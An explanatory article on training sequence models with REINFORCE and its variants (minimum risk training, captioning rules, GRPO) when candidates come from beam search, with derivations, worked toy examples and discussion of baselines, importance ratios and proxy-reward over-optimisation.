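# Training sequence models with REINFORCE on beam-search candidates: variance, top-k selection and over-optimisation of the reward

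## Sequence models, rewards without gradients, and REINFORCE

A sequence model writes its output one piece at a time, such as a translation word by word or a formula symbol by symbol. Developers usually train it to imitate examples, then judge it by a score on the finished output. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, lets them train on the score itself. The model produces one or more outputs for each input, a scoring function rates them, and the training step makes highly rated outputs more probable and poorly rated ones less probable.

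Standard REINFORCE trains a model on random samples of its own output. Researchers in translation, speech recognition and several other fields have also used a variant that takes the outputs from beam search, which looks for the few outputs that the model gives the highest probability. Using beam search removes a source of noise from training, but it also changes the quantity that training maximises. In both forms, the reward only approximates what people want from the output, so a model trained hard enough on it can get a higher reward while its output gets worse.

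### Probability and imitation

The models in question are autoregressive, meaning that each new piece of output depends on the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Write $x$ for the input, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an output of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

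$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The last token marks the end of the output. If a model gives the three tokens of a short output probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the output has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, each token choice is an action, and the complete output receives a reward.

The standard way to train such a model is to show it a reference output $y^*$, usually written by a person, and to minimise the cross-entropy loss

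$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the reference, so a lower loss means a more probable reference. It is smooth in $\theta$ and provides a training signal at every token, so optimising it is stable and takes little compute.

The weakness of cross-entropy training is that the model always continues from the correct earlier tokens, whereas in use it has to continue from its own, mistakes included. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this gap exposure bias and argued that it makes errors accumulate quickly. The loss also penalises each mismatched token separately, so it can miss properties of the sequence as a whole, as Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep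 Learning*. For example, a good translation can do badly under cross-entropy because it puts the right words in a different but legitimate order.

### The scores, and why they have no usable gradient

Developers therefore evaluate finished outputs with metrics for whole sequences. Most of these metrics compare the output with one or more references, and many count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words.

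| Metric | Usual task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Translation | Share of the output's n-grams (usually up to four words) that occur in a reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short |
| ROUGE | Summarisation | Share of the reference's n-grams or word sequences that the output recovers |
| CIDEr | Image captioning | Similarity between a caption's n-grams and those of several human captions, with more weight on rarer n-grams |
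| Word error rate | Speech recognition | Substituted, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the reference |
| Learned metrics | Translation and others | A neural network's prediction of the rating a person would give |

All of these metrics only approximate output quality. BLEU gives no credit for a synonym absent from the references, and word error rate counts a harmless substitution the same as one that reverses the meaning. When such a metric serves as the training signal, we call it a proxy reward, and we call the quality it approximates, usually estimated by human judgement, the true quality.

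Gradient descent uses the slope of the score with respect to each parameter, but choosing discrete words makes that slope useless. Suppose a translation model always picks the most probable word, and at some step it gives "house" a probability of 0.51 and "home" 0.49. A small parameter change that raises "home" to 0.495 leaves the chosen word, the sentence and its BLEU score unchanged. Once "home" passes "house", the sentence changes and the score jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't indicate how to change the parameters. For metrics that count words, the counting isn't differentiable either. A learned metric is a differentiable network, but its input is the chosen tokens, so the gradient still can't pass back through the choice to the model that generated them.

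One possible fix is to avoid choosing a single word at each step. Ranzato and colleagues built a model that passes a weighted blend of the $k$ most probable words to the next step, which keeps it differentiable throughout. They still trained it with a cross-entropy loss, and it hardly helped. It scored 17.77 BLEU on German-to-English translation, against 17.74 for ordinary training, and did slightly worse than ordinary training on summarisation and captioning.

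### The REINFORCE gradient

The way round the obstacle is to optimise an average. The score of one decoded output jumps as the parameters change, but the probability of each possible output changes smoothly, and so does the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for the complete output $y$. The parameters appear only in the probabilities. The reward is a fixed number for each output and needs no derivative, so

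$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In this form the sum is useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a sentence of only ten words it has $10^{40}$ terms. What rescues it is an identity from elementary calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument, so $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$. Substituting gives

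$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the model, so we can estimate it by sampling. Multiplying the gradient of a sampled output's log-probability by the output's score gives an estimate that is correct on average, even with a single sample. The estimate is noisy, because one sample can give a value far from the average.

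The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, so the update for one sample is the cross-entropy update with the model's own output in place of the reference, multiplied by the reward. Ranzato and colleagues note that each sampled word acts as a surrogate target. Every token in the output receives the same multiplier, so if a caption earns a high reward because of one well-chosen noun, the update reinforces the articles and punctuation just as strongly.

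The derivation requires almost nothing of the reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such estimators, stresses that the reward function can be a black box, such as a simulator, as long as it can be evaluated. The distribution, however, must have differentiable probabilities, and its set of possible outputs must not change with the parameters. In the survey's example of the second condition failing, a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. Its mean rises with $\theta$ at a rate of ½, but the estimator returns −½. A sequence model sampled from its full distribution meets the second condition because it gives every token some probability at every parameter setting, whereas the set of sequences in a beam-search list does change with the parameters.

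The identity predates its use on language. The same survey traces it to several groups in the 1960s, including one that worked on nuclear reactor design. The name REINFORCE comes from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, where it stands for the update rule "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update equals that step size times the true gradient of expected reward. The proof extends to episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, as when a model writes a sentence and then receives a BLEU score.

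### Why a baseline is free

A baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the reward before the update, and the difference $r(y) - b$ is the advantage. Subtracting it looks as though it should change the gradient. It does not, because the extra term averages to nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

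The probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For example, if a model has two possible outputs with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the derivatives of their log-probabilities with respect to $p$ are $1/p$ and $-1/(1-p)$. Weighted by the probability of each output, these derivatives sum to $1 - 1 = 0$.

The proof assumes that the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, a condition Williams states explicitly, although the baseline may depend on the input. It also assumes that each output is weighted in the average by its probability under the model. Random sampling produces this weighting automatically, but a fixed list of beam-search outputs does not, so beam candidates need their own update rules.

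Williams also describes what goes wrong without a baseline when a unit has two possible outputs that both earn a positive reward. With $b = 0$, every sample raises the probability of whichever output was drawn. Training becomes a random walk with a drift towards the better output, and it has some chance of settling on the worse one. With a baseline anywhere between the two rewards, every step moves towards the better output, because sampling the worse one now lowers its probability.

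### From MIXER to group-relative training

REINFORCE fails when used to train a text model from scratch. An untrained model picks words almost at random from a vocabulary of thousands, so practically none of its sentences earns a reward it can learn from. Ranzato and colleagues reported that plain REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time on any of their tasks.

MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) starts with a model already trained by cross-entropy for 20 or 25 passes through the data, depending on the task. It then trains the model with REINFORCE on the last two or three words of each sentence and with cross-entropy on the rest. Every five passes, REINFORCE is extended to another two or three words, until it covers the whole sentence. The gradual schedule mattered as well as the pretraining, since training with a mixed loss but no schedule also failed to make progress.

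With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, MIXER raised ROUGE on headline summarisation from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. In each case, the metric used for evaluation was also the reward. The summarisation experiment also tested how far the gains carried over to another metric. Although ROUGE and BLEU both count overlapping words, a model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 from plain cross-entropy training and the 9.32 from training on BLEU.

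Starting from a competent model became the normal practice, and the method's descendants now train large language models. The best known is group-relative training (GRPO, for Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as widely used. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

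$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The mean replaces the second network that earlier methods trained to predict the reward. GRPO also clips the update so that one batch of samples cannot change a token's probability very much. The objective in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), for example, gives no incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20%.

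In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derived the method without its clipping as REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. This baseline does not strictly meet Williams's condition, because the group mean includes the reward of the output it is compared with. The effect is slight. With $G$ independent samples, and before division by the standard deviation, it multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction.

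GRPO draws its group of outputs for each input by sampling, but search can also produce several outputs for one input. Williams assumed that a learner explores through randomness, and remarked in passing that systematic search is sometimes available instead. Ranzato and colleagues used one random sample per sentence, and ended their paper by suggesting that others study more comprehensive search during training.

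### Beam search

The usual systematic search for sequence models is beam search, which was originally used for decoding, or finding a highly probable output when the model is in use. An exact search for the most probable output can take time exponential in the output's length, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible outputs by the vocabulary size. Beam search keeps only the $k$ most probable partial outputs at each step, where $k$ is the beam size. Greedy decoding is the case $k = 1$.

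*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) defines beam search as follows. The search starts from an empty output. At each step, it extends every partial output on the beam by every token in the vocabulary, scores each extension by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and keeps the best $k$. It moves any output that ends with the end marker to a separate set of finished outputs and stops extending it. The search ends when that set holds $k$ outputs.

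The table shows an invented model with $k = 2$ translating a short remark about the weather. Each number is the probability of the whole partial output, and these probabilities rank extensions in the same order as sums of logarithms.

| Step | Extensions considered | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it 0.50; rain 0.30; heavy 0.20 | it; rain |
| 2 | it rains 0.25; it is 0.20; it pours 0.05; rain falls 0.27; rain (end) 0.03 | rain falls; it rains |
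| 3 | rain falls (end) 0.162; rain falls heavily 0.108; it rains heavily 0.150; it rains (end) 0.100 | rain falls (finished); it rains heavily |
| 4 | it rains heavily (end) 0.135; it rains heavily today 0.015 | it rains heavily (finished) |

In the first step, "heavy" drops out because two other words are more probable. In the second, "rains" has probability 0.5 after "it", so "it rains" has probability 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25. "Falls" has probability 0.9 after "rain", so "rain falls" now ranks first at 0.27, although "rain" ranked below "it" in the first step. The search ranks all extensions together, so both of the candidates it keeps could have extended the same word. In the third step, "rain falls" reaches its end marker and leaves the beam. The fourth step completes "it rains heavily", and the search stops because it has two finished outputs.

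Greedy decoding would have followed "it" from the start and returned "it rains heavily" at 0.135, so the wider beam found a more probable output, but not the most probable one. Suppose that after "heavy" the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.95 and then always stops. "Heavy rain" then has probability 0.19, more than either finished output, but the search discarded "heavy" at step 1. A beam-search list therefore only approximates the $k$ most probable outputs.

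Beam-search implementations differ in ways that affect which outputs reach the list. The version in *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) narrows the beam by one whenever an output finishes. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), two widely used libraries, fairseq and Hugging Face's Transformers, stop as soon as they have $k$ finished outputs and discard any unfinished ones, even though one of those might have ended up with a better score.

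A translation system normally returns the top finished output and discards the others. Training on beam candidates keeps the whole list, known as an n-best list, and scores every output in it with the reward. This list is the candidate set, meaning the outputs used for one input in one training step. Beam search returns the same list every time for the same model and input, whereas sampling can return different outputs each time. Beam search selects candidates by probability alone, so an output with a high reward is never scored if its probability is too low to make the list.

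### A model with five outputs

A small example illustrates the difference between the two sources of candidates. Suppose a model can produce only five outputs, A to E, for some input. Each has a probability under the model, a proxy reward that is available during training, and a true quality that is not.

| Output | Probability | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
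| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Weighting each output by its probability gives an expected proxy reward of 0.519 and an expected true quality of 0.423. The proxy reward equals the true quality for four of the five outputs, so the whole gap comes from D, which has the highest proxy reward in the table and the lowest true quality.

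## How the update works when the candidates come from beam search

An update on beam candidates, like a REINFORCE update, is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the outputs on the beam-search list, and the coefficients $c_i$ depend on their rewards. A positive $c_i$ pushes the probability of $y_i$ up and a negative one pushes it down. The list contains each output exactly once, however probable it is, so the coefficients must also set how much each output counts. Some researchers weight the outputs by their renormalised probabilities, some weight them equally, and some add the clipped probability ratio of GRPO.

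### One training step

For one input, the step runs as follows:

1. Run beam search with the current parameters and keep the $k$ finished outputs. This pass records no gradients.
2. Compute the reward of each output.
3. Turn the rewards into coefficients, usually by subtracting a baseline.
4. Feed each output back into the model as if it were a reference, and compute its log-probability with gradients on.
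5. Multiply each log-probability by its coefficient, add the products, and change the parameters in the direction that increases the sum.

The fourth step recomputes probabilities that the search has already computed, because recording gradients during the search would mean storing them for all the partial outputs it later discards. The search also works token by token, whereas a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) can process all the tokens of a complete output in one parallel pass. Cornia, Stefanini and colleagues (2019) note in *Meshed-Memory Transformer for Image Captioning* that this parallelism is unavailable during decoding, because each word can only be generated after the one before it.

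The fifth step treats the list of candidates as fixed. A parameter change could replace one output on the beam with another, but the gradient contains no term for that.

The list also goes out of date as the parameters change. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes online generation, which runs a new search each time an input comes up in training, from offline generation, which produces all lists once before training starts. Offline generation is fast because many machines can run it in parallel with the same model. However, a single update may be enough for the model to rank a stale list correctly, after which it can learn little more from that list.

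### Weighting by renormalised probability

Minimum risk training is based on the risk, which is the expected cost of an output. The cost can be the negative of the reward. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) give an example with three possible translations whose costs are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

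Since the full sum is again out of reach, Shen and colleagues restrict it to a small candidate set and rescale the probabilities to sum to one within that set. In terms of rewards, with $p_i$ short for $p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, training maximises

$$\tilde{J}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\, r_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $q_i$ is the renormalised probability. Smaller values of $\alpha$ make the weights more equal. Shen and colleagues filled the set with up to 100 random samples, minus duplicates, because sampling was easier to run efficiently on their hardware than a search for the top $k$. The formula works for any set, and Edunov and colleagues applied it to beam-search lists with $\alpha = 1$ and a loss of one minus BLEU.

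The speech recognition version counts word errors. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \,\big(W_i - \bar{W}\big)$$

with $\alpha = 1$, where $W_i$ is the number of word errors in candidate $i$ and $\bar{W}$ is the plain average over the list. They argue that a short list is a reasonable stand-in for all possible transcripts because most of the probability is likely to sit on the top few. Their final models used only four candidates.

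To find the coefficients, differentiate $\tilde{J}$. The same identity that gave the REINFORCE gradient turns $\nabla q_i$ into $q_i \nabla \log q_i$. Taking the logarithm of $q_i$ and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log q_i = \alpha\Big(\nabla \log p_i - \sum_{j} q_j \nabla \log p_j\Big)$$

The subtracted term comes from the denominator, since raising one candidate's share must lower the others'. Substituting and collecting terms leaves

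$$\nabla \tilde{J} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \,\big(r_i - \bar{r}_q\big)\, \nabla \log p_i, \qquad \bar{r}_q = \sum_{j} q_j r_j$$

So the coefficient is $c_i = \alpha\, q_i (r_i - \bar{r}_q)$, where the baseline $\bar{r}_q$ is the $q$-weighted average reward of the list. Renormalising alone produces this baseline.

Any baseline added by hand therefore cancels, because replacing $r_i$ with $r_i - b$ also lowers $\bar{r}_q$ by $b$ and leaves the difference unchanged. Prabhavalkar and colleagues subtract $\bar{W}$ to reduce variance and correctly observe that this does not affect the gradient, which means it can't reduce the gradient's variance either. In the version of their loss that uses random samples, which has no denominator, the same subtraction does change the gradient estimate.

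The exponent $\alpha$ matters because the probabilities of whole sentences vary enormously. If two candidates have log-probabilities of −10 and −30, $\alpha = 1$ gives the first nearly 500 million times the weight of the second. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the value Shen and colleagues chose, the weights are about 0.52 and 0.48. For two candidates the coefficients are $\pm\alpha\, q_1 q_2 (r_1 - r_2)$, so they nearly vanish when one candidate has almost all the weight. The update then barely raises the probability of a better candidate that starts with a tiny weight, even if its reward is much higher.

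*Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), which adopted the same value, describes $\alpha$ as setting how strongly training pushes good translations towards high probability. On Chinese-to-English translation, Shen and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ of 0.005 raised BLEU consistently, 0.1 lowered it dramatically, and 0.0001 gave lower BLEU than 0.005. Since $\alpha$ also multiplies the whole gradient, some of these differences may come from a change in step size.

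### Equal weights: the captioning rule

Before image captioning adopted beam candidates, its standard method was self-critical sequence training, a form of REINFORCE that samples one caption and uses the reward of the greedily decoded caption as its baseline. The update makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy one.

Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, ran beam search and sampled captions only from the finished list. They had observed that very few unrestricted samples scored higher than the greedy caption, so training on most samples could only lower the probability of poor captions. The beam usually contained at least one caption with a very high score, which often was not the model's most probable caption. Training could then raise the probability of a good caption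 that the search had already found.

Anderson and colleagues restricted the candidates to the beam to save time, and completed the reward training in a single pass through the data. Their main model's CIDEr score rose from 113.5 after cross-entropy training to 120.1, and a version with simpler image features rose from 105.4 to 111.1. These gains were to be expected because CIDEr was the reward. On SPICE, a caption metric that was not the reward, the main model rose from 20.3 to 21.4, while BLEU on runs of up to four words barely changed, from 36.2 to 36.3. Because these comparisons are between models with and without reward training, they don't isolate the effect of using the beam.

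Cornia and colleagues dropped the random draw and used the whole beam, with the mean reward of the beam as the baseline:

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(r_i - \bar{r}\big)\, \nabla \log p_i, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

They used five candidates, a version of CIDEr as the reward, and a small fixed learning rate of 0.000005. They chose the mean baseline over the greedy one because it slightly improved the final results. Bujimalla, Subedar and Tickoo (2020) compared the two variants in *B-SCST* and kept random sampling for their own method so that the model could explore captions beyond the top few.

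As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every $q_i$ approaches $1/k$ and $\bar{r}_q$ approaches the plain mean, so the gradient of minimum risk training becomes the captioning rule multiplied by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the two updates point in much the same direction for the same set of candidates, unless the candidates' log-probabilities differ by hundreds.

### What the baseline does now

In standard REINFORCE a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero when each output counts in proportion to its probability. In the captioning rule each output on the beam counts $1/k$ and every other output counts nothing. The average

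$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla \log p_i$$

is then generally not zero. It is the direction that raises the average log-probability of the beam, at the expense of everything else the model could produce.

Suppose the rule uses an arbitrary baseline $b$ in place of the mean. Splitting $r_i - b$ into $(r_i - \bar{r}) + (\bar{r} - b)$ gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - b)\, \nabla \log p_i = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla \log p_i}_{\text{better against worse candidates}} + \underbrace{(\bar{r} - b)\, v}_{\text{beam against everything else}}$$

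The first part of the update compares the candidates with one another. The second part does not depend on which candidate is better. It moves probability into the beam when the baseline is below the mean reward and out of the beam when the baseline is above it, and it vanishes only when $b = \bar{r}$. The choice of baseline therefore affects what the model learns, whereas in ordinary REINFORCE it affects only the noise.

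The five-output example from the previous section shows the size of the effect. With $k = 2$ the candidates are A and B, which have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25 and proxy rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the model's parameters are five logits, one per output. A softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The derivative of $\log p_i$ is $1 - p_i$ with respect to output $i$'s own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit $j$.

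For the full gradient of expected reward, the entry for output $i$ is $p_i (r_i - 0.519)$, where 0.519 is the expected reward. For the captioning rule without a baseline, the entry for A is ½ × [0.5 × (1 − 0.40) − 0.6 × 0.40] = 0.030. The remaining entries follow in the same way.

| Update | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of expected reward | −0.008 | +0.020 | −0.033 | +0.046 | −0.026 |
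| Minimum risk, $\alpha = 1$ | −0.024 | +0.024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights, baseline = beam mean (0.55) | −0.025 | +0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights, baseline = reward of A (0.5) | −0.020 | +0.038 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| Equal weights, no baseline | +0.030 | +0.163 | −0.083 | −0.066 | −0.044 |
| Equal weights, no baseline, every reward set to 1 | +0.100 | +0.250 | −0.150 | −0.120 | −0.080 |

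Minimum risk training and the captioning rule with the mean baseline give nearly the same update. Both shift probability from A to B and give C, D and E no gradient, because each rule's coefficients sum to zero. A small step still raises the probabilities of C, D and E slightly, because A loses a little more than B gains. Their probabilities can change much more in a real network, which computes all outputs with shared parameters.

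Without a baseline, the logits of both outputs in the beam rise and those of the three outside it fall. A's logit rises even though its reward is below the model's average. D has the highest reward and E the lowest, but D's logit falls more than E's because D is more probable. The update doesn't use the rewards of C, D and E, because nobody scored them.

The last row shows the effect on its own. If every output earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 whatever the model does, so the true gradient is zero. The update still equals $v$, the largest in the table, and each further step moves more probability into the beam. Subtracting the mean reward makes the update exactly zero.

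The fourth row approximates the method of Anderson and colleagues, assuming that A is the greedy caption and each caption in the beam is equally likely to be drawn. The beam's mean reward exceeds the baseline by only 0.05, so the update moves only a little probability into the beam. This shift would be larger on inputs where the rest of the beam scores much higher than the greedy caption, and would reverse where the rest scores lower. This may be part of why Cornia and colleagues found that the mean reward worked slightly better as a baseline than the greedy caption's reward, although they did not test this explanation.

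Another common baseline is the leave-one-out mean, which is the average of the other candidates' rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that for any group of $k$ rewards, this baseline gives the same advantages as the plain mean, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$. The relation is algebraic, so it also holds for beam lists. With random samples, the leave-one-out mean has the further benefit of meeting Williams's condition that a baseline must not depend on the output it is applied to. Beam lists lose this benefit because the condition keeps the gradient estimate unbiased only when the outputs are drawn at random.

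### The clipped group-relative form

Since 2025, several groups have used beam-search candidates in GRPO. Lee, Huh and colleagues trained a model to rewrite a polynomial as a composition of simpler ones (*Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, 2025). The model did little better than chance on plus and minus signs but got about 90% of the other symbols right. Beam search suits this kind of error because it keeps the structure the model predicts with high probability and varies the signs.

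Their objective, to be maximised, is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \min\!\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that ran the beam search, and $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues decoded 32 candidates for each of eight problems, then made five updates on those candidates before decoding again, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

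At the first of the five updates the model has not yet changed, so every ratio is 1. Since the gradient of $\rho_i$ is $\rho_i \nabla \log p_i$, this update is the captioning rule apart from the penalty. At later updates the coefficient of $\nabla \log p_i$ is $\rho_i A_i / k$. Clipping sets it to zero when a candidate with a positive advantage has become more than 20% more probable, or one with a negative advantage more than 20% less probable.

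The coefficients then no longer sum to zero. If A has lost 5% of its probability after a few updates and B has gained 10%, the coefficients become −0.0238 and +0.0275. Their sum is positive, which adds a small push to move probability into the beam. The sum is generally positive because the ratios grow for candidates with positive advantages, and clipping keeps it small.

Lee and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the five-output example, dividing would turn the advantages of −0.05 and +0.05 into −1 and +1, making the update 20 times as large. With two candidates, the result is always −1 and +1, whether the rewards are 0.50 and 0.51 or 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, outputs for very easy or very hard inputs can have almost equal rewards, and dividing by the small standard deviation makes the gradient unstable. Beam candidates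 that differ by only a word or two are also likely to have almost equal rewards.

Recommendation systems use related objectives. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained a language model to generate the title of the next item a customer will choose. They standardised the rewards and applied the ratio token by token. Random sampling repeatedly returned the same few titles, whereas a beam of 16 gave 16 different ones. *Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (2026) also fills the GRPO group by beam search, restricted to sequences that identify real items.

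*LocalSUG* (2026), a system that suggests search queries for local services, clips the ratio without taking the minimum and puts a reference model in the denominator. With clipping alone, a candidate whose ratio is outside the clipping range receives no gradient, whatever the sign of its advantage. In the version of Lee and colleagues, a candidate that has become too probable still receives a gradient if its advantage is negative, so training can make it less probable again.

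A beam list is ranked, and all three of these last systems with published reward formulas use the ranking. Tan and colleagues give the correct item a reward of 1 and every wrong item a penalty that is largest for those the model ranks highest. LocalSUG also penalises wrong suggestions that rank above the right one. Lee and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by $e^{-\text{rank}/k}$, intending to move correct answers up the list. With 32 candidates, the reward falls from 0.97 at the top to 0.37 at the bottom. When the list contains several correct answers, this favours the ones near the top. When it contains only one, the factor weakens the update most when that answer has furthest to move up, because the update treats the rank as a fixed number.

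### Why the ratio is not an importance weight

In ordinary GRPO the ratio has a statistical purpose. Generating outputs is expensive, so training makes several updates on each batch, and after the first one the outputs come from a slightly outdated model. According to *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), weighting by the ratio approximates the update that outputs from the current model would have given. The technique is importance sampling, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the identity behind it. For any function $f$ of the output,

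$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}\left[\frac{p(y)}{s(y)}\, f(y)\right] = \sum_{y} s(y)\, \frac{p(y)}{s(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[f(y)\big]$$

The denominator $s(y)$ must be the probability that the procedure selected $y$, and it must be above zero for every output that contributes to the right-hand side. If the outputs are random samples from the old model, $s(y)$ is $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ and both conditions hold.

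Beam search always selects the outputs on its list and never selects any others, so the true selection probabilities are 1 and 0, not $p_{\text{old}}(y)$. Using $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ as the denominator therefore gives a wrong estimate even before the model has changed. When the old and new models are identical, all ratios are 1, and a valid estimate of expected reward in the five-output example would average 0.519, but the beam gives 0.55 every time. Using the true selection probability of 1 as the denominator gives 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35, which is the part of the expected reward that A and B contribute. The remaining 0.169 comes from C, D and E, which the beam never selects, so no reweighting of A and B can recover it.

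Earlier research on learning from translation logs faced the same problem. A commercial translation service shows users its most probable translation, so its logs contain ratings only for outputs picked without randomness. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) explains that importance sampling can't correct such logs, and sets the selection probability to 1. The objective is then the sum of each logged translation's reward times its current probability. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that a model maximises this sum by giving every logged translation with a positive reward a probability of 1, however low that reward is. Beam training without a baseline fails in the same way.

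Their remedy was to renormalise, as minimum risk training does, but across the whole log rather than across candidates for one input. Raising the probability of a bad translation then takes weight from better ones. In simulations with deterministic logs, the renormalised objective improved BLEU by 0.67 on transcribed talks and 0.94 on news. An update can evidently be useful even if it is a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. Similarly, Lee and colleagues concede that beam search makes the mean reward in their method less suitable as a baseline in the traditional sense, but argue that reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones still gives a valid signal.

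Papers also disagree about whether to compute the ratio for each token or for the whole output. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues for the whole output, because the reward is also for the whole output. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between a biased token ratio with low variance and an unbiased sequence ratio with high variance. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) argues that each ratio is unbiased, but for a different objective. All of these arguments depend on random sampling. Beam candidates are not random samples, so neither ratio is a correction for them.

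Clipping the ratio still limits how far one batch can move the model, wherever the candidates came from. The limit is tight when the ratio covers a whole output, because small changes in the token probabilities multiply. For an output of 50 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 0.37% reaches the 20% bound. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* avoids this dependence on length by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios.

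### Practical choices

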